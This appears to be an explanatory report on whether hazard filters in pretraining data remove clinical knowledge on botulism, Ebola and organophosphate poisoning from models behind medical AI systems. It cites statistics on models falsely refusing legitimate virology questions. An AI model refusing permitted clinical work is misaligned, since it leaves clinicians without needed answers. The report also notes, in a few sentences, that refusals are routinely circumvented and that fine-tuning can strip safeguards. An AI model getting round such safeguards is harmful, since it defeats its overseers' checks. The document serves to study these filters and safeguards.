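# Medical AI systems and the knowledge of toxins and pathogens that filtered general models lack

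## Response knowledge, hazard filters and medical AI systems

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, and most of their knowledge comes from the text their developers train them on. Some developers use a hazard filter, which removes documents about dangerous chemicals, toxins and pathogens from that text before training, so that the finished model will be of little use to someone who wants to do harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that searches each document for listed keywords and, in one version, passes the suspicious ones to a small program that checks them more closely.

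Developers have reason to filter even when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests, because people keep finding ways around refusals and anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work from the research group that led it, argues that even a model with no working refusals is unlikely to help an attacker if it doesn't know the subject.

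Doctors need some of the material that hazard filters remove. Knowledge that can serve both protection and harm is called dual-use knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) gives virology as a standard example, because the facts behind a vaccine also make a biological threat easier to create. Some hospitals cannot count on their staff to know the subject already. *Introduction to Treating Patients Exposed to Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN)* (Sardarian, Givens and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 survey in which 39 of 164 US residency programmes in emergency medicine offered no toxicology rotation.

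One reply is to keep the knowledge out of general models and put it in medical AI systems instead. These systems are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or advice about diagnosing or treating a patient. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote. A supplier could let its model consult databases of dual-use knowledge only when it serves trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions another possibility, a training method that confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users.

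Both describe what suppliers could do, but neither is evidence that the medical system a hospital buys today can explain how to treat botulism. This is worth checking because medical systems are usually built from general ones. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for building them into seven kinds, all of which start from an existing model that the builder either retrains or leaves as it is.

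### What a clinician needs to know

Response knowledge is what a clinician needs in order to recognise, treat, contain and report a poisoning or a dangerous infection. It has six parts:

1. suspecting the agent from the patient's signs and history
2. confirming it with a test
3. decontaminating or isolating the patient, and protecting staff
4. giving the antidote or drug, if there is one
5. supporting breathing, circulation and fluids while the patient recovers
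6. reporting the case to the health authorities

Response knowledge does not include how to make, obtain or spread a toxin or pathogen. But a filter that drops whole documents cannot keep the treatment section of an article and discard the rest, so it can remove response knowledge along with the material it was meant to catch.

**Botulism** is a paralysing illness caused by a toxin from *Clostridium* bacteria. The *Clinical Overview of Botulism*, a page for clinicians from the US public health agency CDC, describes weakness that affects both sides of the body equally, always starts with the nerves of the head and then moves down. The patient has double vision, drooping eyelids and slurred speech, but sensation and thinking stay normal. Doctors most often mistake it for Guillain-Barré syndrome or myasthenia gravis, two other causes of weakness. Finding the toxin in blood, stool or food confirms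 the diagnosis, but the test often takes days, and CDC tells doctors not to wait for the result.

Doctors who suspect botulism should immediately call the state health department, which offers expert advice and arranges release of the antitoxin. The call also serves as the report that US rules require. *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* (2021) calls the antitoxin the only specific therapy. It neutralises toxin still circulating in the blood, so it stops the paralysis from spreading but does not reverse it. Patients with severe cases may need a ventilator for weeks to months, and about 5% of all patients die. An AI system that described the antitoxin perfectly but didn't mention the call would leave the doctor without the drug.

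**Ebola virus disease** tests other parts of the list. The World Health Organization describes early symptoms of fever, fatigue, muscle pain, headache and sore throat, much like those of malaria or typhoid. Bleeding is less frequent than people think and can come late. Travel history therefore matters a good deal. CDC's *Ambulatory Care Evaluation of Patients with Possible Ebola* (2026) has clinic staff ask first whether the patient has been in an affected country in the past 21 days, and then look for fever or other symptoms. If both answers are yes, staff put the patient in a private room, enter only in a face shield, surgical mask, fluid-resistant gown and two pairs of gloves, and phone the health department immediately. A laboratory test for the virus's genetic material (RT-PCR) can confirm the infection.

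The choice of drug depends on the virus. Three related viruses cause large outbreaks, but the name "Ebola virus disease" applies to only one of the resulting diseases, for which WHO strongly recommends either of two antibody treatments. No treatment is approved for the diseases caused by the other two, Sudan virus and Bundibugyo virus, and patients depend on fluids and other supportive care. WHO's guideline for the whole virus family covers monitoring, shock and the treatment of suspected bacterial co-infections.

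This distinction matters in a current outbreak. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as of 2 December 2026. The two antibodies are approved for a different virus, so a system that presents them as approved treatment for these patients is wrong. WHO's *Ebola disease* dates the detection of the outbreak to May 2026, so training text that ends before then contains nothing about it, whether or not the text was filtered.

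**Organophosphate poisoning** is the common one of the three. Organophosphates are found in pesticides, nerve agents and some medicines. They block an enzyme that normally switches off certain nerve signals, so the patient drools, sweats, vomits and struggles to breathe through fluid in the lungs. The pupils often shrink, muscles twitch and then fail, and seizures may follow. *From Cholinergic Crisis to Anticholinergic Delirium*, a case report, says that self-poisoning with these pesticides has historically killed more than 100,000 people a year. Clinicians diagnose the poisoning mainly from its signs. Sardarian and colleagues teach military medical students a quick check for chemical exposure that covers consciousness, respiration, eyes, secretions and skin.

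Treatment starts with protecting staff, because some have fallen ill after close contact with patients. The American Heart Association's *Part 10*, a chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, recommends wearing protective equipment, removing contaminated clothing and washing the skin with soap and water. It advises giving atropine immediately and doubling the dose every five minutes until the chest is clear and the pulse and blood pressure recover. It also recommends early intubation, benzodiazepines for seizures, and avoiding succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant whose effect can last for hours in these patients.

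Experts disagree about pralidoxime, an antidote that reactivates the blocked enzyme. The American Heart Association calls its use reasonable, but Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interventions in Organophosphate Poisoning*, reviewed 19 systematic reviews and found the evidence on this class of drug too weak to recommend it or reject it. A good answer from an AI system would recommend atropine firmly and describe the benefit of pralidoxime as uncertain. A filter could also affect everyday medicine. Doctors treat organophosphate pesticide poisoning and nerve-agent exposure in much the same way, so a filter aimed at nerve agents may well remove text about the pesticides too.

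### How a model comes to hold a fact

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, and each prediction slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model gains most of its general knowledge at this stage, which is also when a hazard filter acts. The resulting general model is called the base model when someone builds a specialised system from it.

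Continued pretraining extends a model's original pretraining with text from one field. *Advances in Large Language Models for Medicine* (2025) lists medical collections that include patient records, clinical guidelines, textbooks and academic papers. Ren and colleagues describe one system whose builders used 3.5 million patient records. Even a collection of that size probably holds few cases of botulism and perhaps none of Ebola, so a model is more likely to learn about these diseases from guidelines and textbooks.

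Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, typically questions with good answers. It mainly shapes how the model responds. Medical experts write the best examples, but their time is expensive, so many builders use a stronger AI model instead. If that model refuses questions about toxins, the set will presumably lack answers to those questions. Some builders add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring method rewards the better ones.

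Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a clinician asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model, which uses them to answer. The model can therefore draw on the CDC page on botulism even if that page was not in its training data.

### Three reasons for a missing answer

Suppose a doctor describes a patient with drooping eyelids and spreading weakness, asks a model about botulism, and gets no useful answer. The model may never have learned the facts. It may have learned them but refused to answer because its developer trained it to decline similar questions. Or a safety classifier, a separate model that screens questions or answers and stops those it classifies as dangerous, may have blocked the exchange. Refusing or blocking a legitimate question like this one is a false refusal.

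Refusals and blocks are usually visible, and the doctor can then turn to a colleague or a textbook. Ignorance is harder to spot because a model that lacks a fact will often produce a fluent wrong answer. Lee and colleagues applied different safeguards against hazardous biology questions to a mid-sized general model, then asked it ordinary virology questions from a standard exam set, without answer options. The unmodified model got 34.3% right. After plain refusal training it got 21.7% right and declined 48.2%. After one kind of unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has, it got 5.4% right and declined none. A gentler unlearning method left it at 24.7%, also without a refusal. These were exam questions, and the safeguards were the researchers' own, so the percentages are weak evidence about any product. Hospitals should still worry that a model can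 lose a good deal of benign knowledge without ever declining to answer.

False refusals can also be far more common than necessary. On a multiple-choice version of the exam, the refusal-trained model declined 97 of 166 virology questions. Lee and colleagues reduced this to 33 with a method that keeps the hazardous text in training, marks it with a special symbol, and teaches the model both the hazardous answer and the refusal. However, the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and the method depends on outsiders never obtaining the model's parameters.

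Each failure needs a different fix. If the model lacks the knowledge, more medical text or retrieval may supply it. If the model refuses to answer, further training can reduce the refusals. If a separate classifier blocks the answer, medical training of the model won't change that, and the hospital or the builder has to raise the problem with whoever runs the classifier.

### Four ways to build a medical system

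A builder can retrain an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change), pay to query a closed model through a supplier's interface, or train a model from scratch. The builder can also add retrieval to an open-weight or closed model. The choice largely determines which of the three failures the system is prone to.

| What the builder does | Facts missing from the base model | Trained refusals | Safety classifiers |
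|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains an open-weight model | Stay missing unless the new training text supplies them | May weaken | None unless the builder or host adds one |
| Calls a closed model | Stay missing | Stay unless the supplier changes them | The supplier decides |
| Adds retrieval to either | Within reach if the search finds the right document | Stay | Stay, and may react to the retrieved text as well |
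| Trains from scratch | Depend on the text the builder picks | The builder decides | The builder decides |

Retraining an open-weight model gives the builder the most freedom for a moderate cost, but it closes some gaps more easily than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo a safeguard that developers had added after pretraining, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from models whose pretraining data had been filtered. A medical builder could therefore remove a base model's refusals by accident without filling the gaps in its knowledge.

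A builder who uses a closed model usually cannot inspect its training data, and the supplier can monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Retrieval looks like the easiest way to supply knowledge a model lacks. EleutherAI reports that filtered models came close to unfiltered ones when researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, though the test did not involve searching for the passage.

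Training from scratch offers the most control, but few can afford to do it well. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models, which are small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and still did not aim to match the best models of that size. A builder who starts from a public collection of web text would also have to check whether someone had already filtered it.

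### What a buyer would have to find out

The claim that medical systems will fill the gap is really a chain of claims, and a hospital, regulator or researcher can take them one at a time:

1. Do hazard filters remove response knowledge, or only material that clinicians can do without?
2. Which base model does a given medical product use, and did its developer filter the training data?
3. Does the product refuse or block legitimate questions about poisonings and infections, and whose safeguard is responsible?
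4. If the base model lacks the knowledge, does medical training put it back?
5. Can the system look up what it does not remember, in documents that are correct and current?
6. How does the complete product perform on cases like the three above, including the phone call and the protective equipment?
7. Do clinicians turn to such systems at all when they suspect a poisoning or a dangerous infection?

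## What hazard filters remove from clinical knowledge

Before O'Brien and colleagues published their experiment in August 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering their training data for dangerous content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how. The researchers, whose work later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describe each step of their filter, print samples of the text it removed, and compare models that differ only in their training data. Their experiment is therefore useful for checking whether a hazard filter also removes the knowledge needed to respond to those hazards.

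O'Brien and colleagues targeted only biology. They wanted their models to do badly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in a biological attack. The test's makers also compiled 24,453 papers on the same subjects and 66,360 on general biology, all from PubMed, a large index of medical research. O'Brien and colleagues used the first collection as examples of text to remove and the second as examples of text to keep. So the filter's examples of dangerous text come from the same literature in which doctors report how they treat infections.

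### How the filter works

The first step is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To make it, O'Brien and colleagues had a general language model list the specialised terms in 15,231 of the target papers, then, in a second pass, keep those that seemed relevant to biological risk on their own. They also dropped any term with less than 40% of its occurrences in target papers. This rule is fairly lenient, because a term could stay on the list even if it appeared more often in ordinary biology papers than in target papers.

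A program then searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data, and more than 90% pass at this stage.

The second step is a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a document belongs to the target material. It processes long documents in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold, so a long guideline on viral fevers could disappear because of one passage on virology. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they usually set the threshold at 0.0105, or about 1%.

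They trained their models in two stages. The main stage used about 410 million web documents. The final stage used a smaller collection, half of it web text and the rest mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia and instruction-and-answer material. Three versions of the filter combine the two steps differently:

| Version | How it works | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, final stage |
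|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist alone in both stages | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | Blocklist alone in the main stage, blocklist and classifier in the final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra-weak | Blocklist and classifier in both stages, with the threshold raised to 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The weak version's name is misleading because its main stage is identical to the strong version's, removing about 34.5 million documents without using the classifier. The extra-weak version removes a document only when the classifier rates it more likely than not to be a target. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained this way but left it out of their main tests, which is a pity because the extra-weak version probably kept the most clinical text.

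### What the filtered models lost

| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.79 | 39.91 | 41.16 |
| WMDP-Bio without easily guessed questions | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| WMDP-Bio without the options in view | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |
| Average of MMLU and three tests of reading and everyday reasoning | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.88 |

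Guessing gives a score of about 25% on WMDP-Bio. The second row leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the third row, the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. In this format, both filters lowered the model's score to roughly the level of guessing.

Scores on the general tests barely changed. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and stayed level with the weak one. The overall average rose with the weak filter, but nearly all of the rise came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which has little to do with treating patients.

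O'Brien and colleagues also checked harmless biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. That was reasonable for their purpose, since a drop in virology might only mean that the filter was working. But a doctor treating Ebola needs virology, so such a drop would also be a clinical loss. Lee and colleagues found large losses in virology when they tried other safeguards, so it would be unwise to assume that filtering causes none.

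MMLU includes medical subjects, and these stayed in the average of the remaining 53 subjects, but an average that broad would hide most of the damage. If all subjects counted equally, a 20-point drop in one subject alone would lower the average by only about 0.4 points. The models were also weak before any filtering. One that scores 45% on MMLU unfiltered may know so little toxicology that filtering makes little difference, and a stronger model could lose more.

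### What was in the removed text

O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms from the blocklist. Many are laboratory terms, such as the names of cell lines and enzymes. Others could appear in any infectious disease textbook, including "filoviruses" (the family to which Ebola belongs), "inactivated vaccine", "herpes simplex virus type 1", "immunosuppressive therapies" and the HIV drug elvitegravir.

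The sample also includes "microcephaly", the abnormally small head that Zika virus can cause in newborns, and "aedes albopictus", a mosquito that can carry the virus. Since two terms are enough to remove a page, the blocklist on its own would remove a page of pregnancy advice that mentioned both.

The paper also shows twelve documents that the weak filter removed from the final training set, two chosen at random from each of six sources. These had failed both steps, so the classifier had not rescued them. Some are medical:

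- a news article about the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and other deadly viruses, with a short summary
- a Wikipedia article on combination antibiotics, which explains why doctors give two drugs together against resistant bacteria
- an abstract on patients with hepatitis B
- an abstract on whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease
- a report on a possible drug target in lung-transplant rejection

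The filter also removed documents whose only connection with biology is a mention of Covid-19, and some with no connection at all. They include an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about making software harder to copy.

Twelve documents are far too few to show how often a filter removes treatment advice, and none of them is a treatment guideline. The Ebola article is for general readers, and a doctor would learn almost nothing from it. The article on antibiotics is a better example of clinical knowledge lost to filtering, since it describes a routine part of treating resistant infections.

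In a wider look at random samples, O'Brien and colleagues found that the removed scientific papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology, while the removed question-and-answer posts from programming and science forums were mostly false alarms. Scientific papers and web pages made up the vast majority of what the filters removed from the final set, so the loss falls heavily on the kind of literature that contains case reports and drug trials. The team did not release the removed text, as a precaution, so outsiders cannot count the clinical guidelines in it.

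### How many of the removed documents were harmless

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on 30,330 labelled documents. It caught 98% of the targets, but its precision was only 44%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are targets, so 56 of every 100 documents that the blocklist flagged in this test were not what the researchers wanted to remove. (A later paper by other researchers quotes this as the classifier's precision, but it belongs to the blocklist alone.)

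A filter's precision depends on the documents it screens as well as on the filter itself, so we cannot conclude from the 56% that about 19 million of the 34.5 million documents removed in the main stage were harmless. In the paper, the same blocklist had a precision of 58% on a version of the test set without ordinary web pages and 44% once they were added.

Targets made up 36% of the larger test set. They must be much rarer in general web text, since the blocklist flags only 8.42% of it. When targets are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged documents. But the harmless documents in the test set were unusually likely to trigger the blocklist, because many were biology papers and the blocklist had already flagged the added web pages.

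Two figures suggest that nearly nine in ten of the web pages removed by the blocklist alone were harmless, although O'Brien and colleagues do not make this estimate themselves. They had a language model label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. By the paper's counts, the model labelled 8,538 of them, or about 11%, as targets. The extra-weak filter removed 0.94% of the main collection, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed alone. These two figures are not independent, because the classifier learned partly from the same labels, and the labels came from a model rather than from experts.

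The number of pages removed does not show how many held response knowledge. Many were probably news about the economic and social effects of Covid-19, which O'Brien and colleagues identify as a common source of false alarms. A filter can remove a lot of harmless text but keep every page on botulism, or remove very little text but lose the most useful of those pages.

### Anthropic's experiment with all four weapon classes

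In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their filter targeted information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so unlike a biology filter, it could also affect text on organophosphates.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of recognising dangerous text and chose a classifier that scores every document, without a blocklist to screen them first. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model with the filter and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's score above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). It caused no significant loss in chemistry and biology exam questions, MMLU as a whole, mathematics,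 code or prose.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter had a larger effect. By the same measure, its weak version removed about half of the above-chance score on WMDP-Bio, excluding easily guessed questions. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is rough. But Anthropic's result on benign tests came with a fairly modest reduction in hazardous knowledge, and a developer who wanted a larger reduction might have to accept more damage to benign knowledge. When Chen and colleagues made their filter too aggressive, the main damage was to chemistry and biology, the two benign subjects closest to medicine.

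The test of the classifier also leaves out the difficult cases. The harmless examples were a language model's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions. Advice on treating a nerve-agent casualty falls between the two. The chosen classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and the share of harmful examples caught, but that score is weak evidence of how it would handle such advice.

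Chen and colleagues tested another classifier that scored even higher on the artificial examples, at 0.96, but adding it as a second check produced a filter that slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that the score carried over poorly because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They also read samples of the text that their filter had flagged and found that it matched their target, which is reassuring, but they do not say how many samples they read.

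Neither experiment tested a model on treating poisoned or infected patients, but a much smaller one partly measured medical knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English Wikipedia without the articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They then measured how well it predicted unseen articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It did worse than an unfiltered model, even though articles on those three subjects had stayed in the training data. A stricter filter that also removed those subjects made the predictions even worse. Both filtered models were slightly better than the unfiltered one at predicting articles on culture, geography and history, because they had spent more of their training on them.

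A model can therefore do well on general tests while its medical knowledge gets worse. Shilov and colleagues removed a whole science and reported only an average for the three neighbouring subjects, so the size of the effect they found can't be applied to hazard filters. But their result is a good reason not to treat a stable average on general tests as proof that a model has kept its clinical knowledge.

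### Which clinical facts are most exposed

None of these experiments shows which facts about botulism, Ebola or organophosphates a filter would remove. The way the filters work suggests that a model is more likely to lose facts specific to one rare agent than treatments that a rare illness shares with common ones. A model can learn a fact from any document that states it, so its knowledge depends on how many of those documents remain after filtering. The shared treatments also appear in ordinary clinical text, so they should mostly survive. Facts tied to a single rare agent appear in fewer documents, and those documents are more likely to contain the terms that a filter looks for.

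| Case | Probably safer | Probably more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Organophosphate poisoning | Supporting breathing, benzodiazepines for seizures | Doubling the atropine dose until the chest is clear, the uncertain benefit of pralidoxime |
| Botulism | Care of a patient on a ventilator | The antitoxin, and the call to the health department that releases it |
| Ebola disease | Fluids, treatment of shock and of bacterial co-infections | The 21-day travel question, and which virus the two antibodies are for |

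**Organophosphate poisoning** should be the least affected of the three by a biology filter, which doesn't target it. A chemical weapons filter is more likely to remove material on it, but pesticide poisoning is common enough to have a large literature of its own, much of which never mentions weapons. Atropine has other uses in emergency medicine, so a model would almost certainly know the drug, but it might not know how much more of it these patients can need.

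**Botulism** is more likely to be affected by the filter. The WMDP-Bio questions mention botulinum toxin at least once, so papers about it may have contributed to the blocklist. A filtered model should still know something about diagnosing botulism, because texts on Guillain-Barré syndrome often list it among the alternatives. The antitoxin has no similar coverage outside the botulism literature. A model could then sensibly recommend a ventilator and close observation but omit the antitoxin, the one drug that stops the paralysis from spreading.

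**Ebola disease** requires both general care and specific knowledge. Any text on severe infection covers fluids and shock, but the distinction between Ebola virus and its relatives Sudan virus and Bundibugyo virus appears mostly in specialised writing, where a word like "filoviruses" is hard to avoid. One more listed term would be enough for the blocklist to remove the document.

There are reasons to doubt the hypothesis. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from terms that rarely occur in general text, so a public-health page in plain language may pass even if it deals only with botulism. Such pages often contain the practical facts that seem most at risk of being lost, including whom to call. A small model may also fail to learn rare facts properly even without filtering, in which case the filter removes little that the model would have known.

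That second doubt is weaker for large models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites experiments in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. If a filter targets clinical text on Ebola, it may therefore reduce a large model's clinical knowledge of the disease more than a small model's.

The hypothesis is easy to test because O'Brien and colleagues have released both filtered and unfiltered models. A researcher could test both models on treatments shared across agents and on facts specific to one agent. If the hypothesis is right, the gap between the models should be clearly larger for the agent-specific facts. Ebola and botulism would be the fairest cases, since the filter was not aimed at chemicals.

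### Whether a more precise filter would avoid the loss

O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters probably have high false-positive rates and that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests miss. They see this as an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve, not an inherent limit of filtering. In their blog post, they conclude from the small effect on general tests that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much, and they expect better filters to remove far less.

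O'Brien and colleagues' own results support part of this. In the final stage, the weak filter removed about half as many documents as the strong one. They replaced the removed documents with text that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific writing about the same. The resulting model regained nearly all of the 1.7 MMLU points lost with the strong filter, and its WMDP-Bio scores stayed low.

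Replacing filtered documents with biology papers that passed the filter is less convincing as a remedy for the loss of clinical knowledge. It maintains the amount of biology in the training data, but a paper on plant viruses doesn't teach a model about botulinum antitoxin. If the classifier removes most of the documents that explain the antitoxin, the replacements will come from other subjects. The model's score on a general biology exam would then recover, but a poisons specialist would see no recovery in its knowledge of the antitoxin.

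A more precise definition of what to remove would help more. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts biological questions by what an answer would let someone do, not simply by which agent the question names. Only the narrowest and most dangerous tier is meant for removal from training data. A second tier is for vetted scientists, and a third contains harmless questions, including basic ones about dangerous subjects, that models should always answer. Advice on treating botulism would presumably belong in the third tier. BioTIER tests refusals, though, so a developer would still have to build a filter that can make the same distinctions across hundreds of millions of documents.

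Filters can also remove less than a whole document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filters that act on individual tokens, which could in principle remove a dangerous passage from an article and keep the section on treatment. The experiments try to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They are useful for studying how filtering one subject affects a related one, but they don't show whether a filter for weapons knowledge would spare medicine.

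A more precise safeguard can also be easier to undo. *DETER* (2026) again uses medicine as the practice target, and adds a step that trains the model against the unwanted text. Applying this step only to medical tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than applying it to whole documents, but the model then relearned medicine more easily. False positives also do more harm with this method, because it can train the model against the content of a harmless document, whereas ordinary filtering only leaves the document out.

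Even a very good filter would have to deal with knowledge that is both hazardous and clinically useful. Marshall and colleagues' second tier, for example, includes methods for measuring how much of a pathogen is present. Hospital laboratories also measure this when they track the amount of virus in a patient's blood.

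## Finding out which base model a medical system uses and whether it was filtered

A hospital needs to worry about filtered-out response knowledge only if someone filtered the base model inside its product. The product's name rarely reveals this, so the hospital has to work backwards from the product to the training data:

1. Identify the product and the function in use, since one brand can cover several.
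2. Get the name and exact version of the base model.
3. Check whether the developer built that model from another one, or trained it on another one's output.
4. Find what each developer has published about filtering.
5. Note what the statement leaves out, such as the subjects covered, the amount of text removed and the effect on medical knowledge.

A developer may report a hazard filter, report filtering only for other things such as pornography or personal data, or publish nothing relevant. Silence doesn't prove there was no hazard filter. O'Brien and colleagues point out that competition and the risk of copyright suits discourage companies from describing their training data. But silence is still weak evidence that there was no filter, because a developer that wants to look careful has a reason to announce one.

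### What developers report about their general models

OpenAI makes the clearest statement about filtering in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports that the company removed "certain harmful data" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects while pretraining its two open-weight gpt-oss models. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

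Reusing the filters implies that GPT-4o also had a hazard filter, so the same caution applies to any medical product built on it. The halving may matter just as much to a hospital, because it affects harmless biology too. If OpenAI dropped half the papers at random, a fact found in hundreds of them would almost certainly remain in the training data, but a fact found in only two would be lost about a quarter of the time. OpenAI has not named the datasets, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they included clinical literature.

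OpenAI also imitated a well-funded attacker by training gpt-oss-120b further on biology data from experts and on web browsing. The model still didn't reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability in biological and chemical risk. The result doesn't show what the filter achieved, since an unfiltered model of the same size might have fallen short too. It also doesn't show whether the model can explain how to treat botulism.

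Google has been vaguer about Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering for unsafe utterances, personal information and other sensitive data. Gemma 4 followed in April 2026. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) mentions "safety filtering" and gives pornographic, violent and child-abuse material as examples of what the company may remove. NVIDIA, which offers one of the Gemma 4 models on its platform, lists filtering for child-abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. None of these descriptions mentions chemical or biological hazards, although "safety" could include them.

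Buyers also have to guess whether OpenAI filtered CBRN material out of the training data for its newer models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and doesn't mention CBRN. OpenAI used CBRN filters on GPT-4o and gpt-oss, so it probably still uses them.

Many older medical systems build on Meta's Llama models. In its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta said it left out sites with a lot of personal information but did no further filtering, partly to keep the model useful for tasks such as recognising hate speech. For Llama 3, in 2024, it also removed adult sites and sites it ranked as harmful under its own safety standards. It is unclear whether those standards cover pages on nerve agents.

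Some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, and less documentation of their training data is available. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. The research group AI Accountability Lab reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it found 39 summaries by early August, only one of them from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. It found none for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and none from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also has an entry for DeepSeek, with a grade of D+.

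If a summary is missing, the developer may still have made a statement elsewhere, so a buyer should also check its technical report and model card. The buyer might also look at *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose. It covers 13 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek but not Moonshot.

| General model | Published account of filtering | Hazard filter |
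|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | CBRN filters, which OpenAI later reused | Yes |
| gpt-oss (2025) | The same CBRN filters, and several biology datasets cut by about half | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | "Quality and safety" | Not stated |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Unsafe utterances, personal and sensitive data | Not stated |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Pornographic, violent and child-abuse material, and "safety" | Not stated |
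| Llama 2 (2023) | Sites with much personal information, nothing further | No, by Meta's account |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Adult sites, sites ranked as harmful, personal information | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | A second-hand report of some CBRN filtering | Probably |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | No EU summary found in August 2026 | Unknown |

Even where this table has a "yes", a hospital can learn little about what the filter removed. For example, it can find out that gpt-oss had a hazard filter, but not whether that filter removed CDC's page on botulism, because OpenAI has not published the kind of detail that O'Brien and colleagues gave about their filter.

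### Why Anthropic decided against relying on filters

The entry for Claude Opus 4 comes from a public discussion in 2026 about whether filtering works on large models. Jerry Wei, who works at Anthropic on safeguards against misuse, had explained on X why the company considered filtering poorly suited to chemical and biological weapons.

Wei accepted that filtering has one main attraction, which is that nobody can extract knowledge a model doesn't have. But when Anthropic removed only text directly related to the weapons, the models' abilities in these fields fell relatively little. Wei expected this to become more of a problem as models do more of their own research with tools. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and to be effective it would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred safety classifiers,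 which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, was glad that Wei had shared this but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. He asked, among other things:

- How much neighbouring dual-use knowledge did the models lose as their dangerous abilities fell?
- Was the filter a simple blocklist or something with several stages?
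- Did Anthropic replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or train on more safe data afterwards?
- Did the tests measure textbook knowledge, or practical tasks that experts had designed?
- Did Anthropic run these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

For a hospital, the question about neighbouring knowledge is the important one, and Wei gave no figures that would answer it.

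The two accounts conflict less than they seem. O'Brien's team mostly tested small models on multiple-choice questions, without documents to consult. Anthropic wanted much larger models to remain unhelpful to an attacker even when the models could search for information. Filtering can work well on multiple-choice questions and still not achieve that. Wei's description of narrow filtering also fits the modest effect that Chen and colleagues measured.

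If Wei is right, a filter narrow enough to spare most response knowledge would do too little for a developer with Anthropic's aims.

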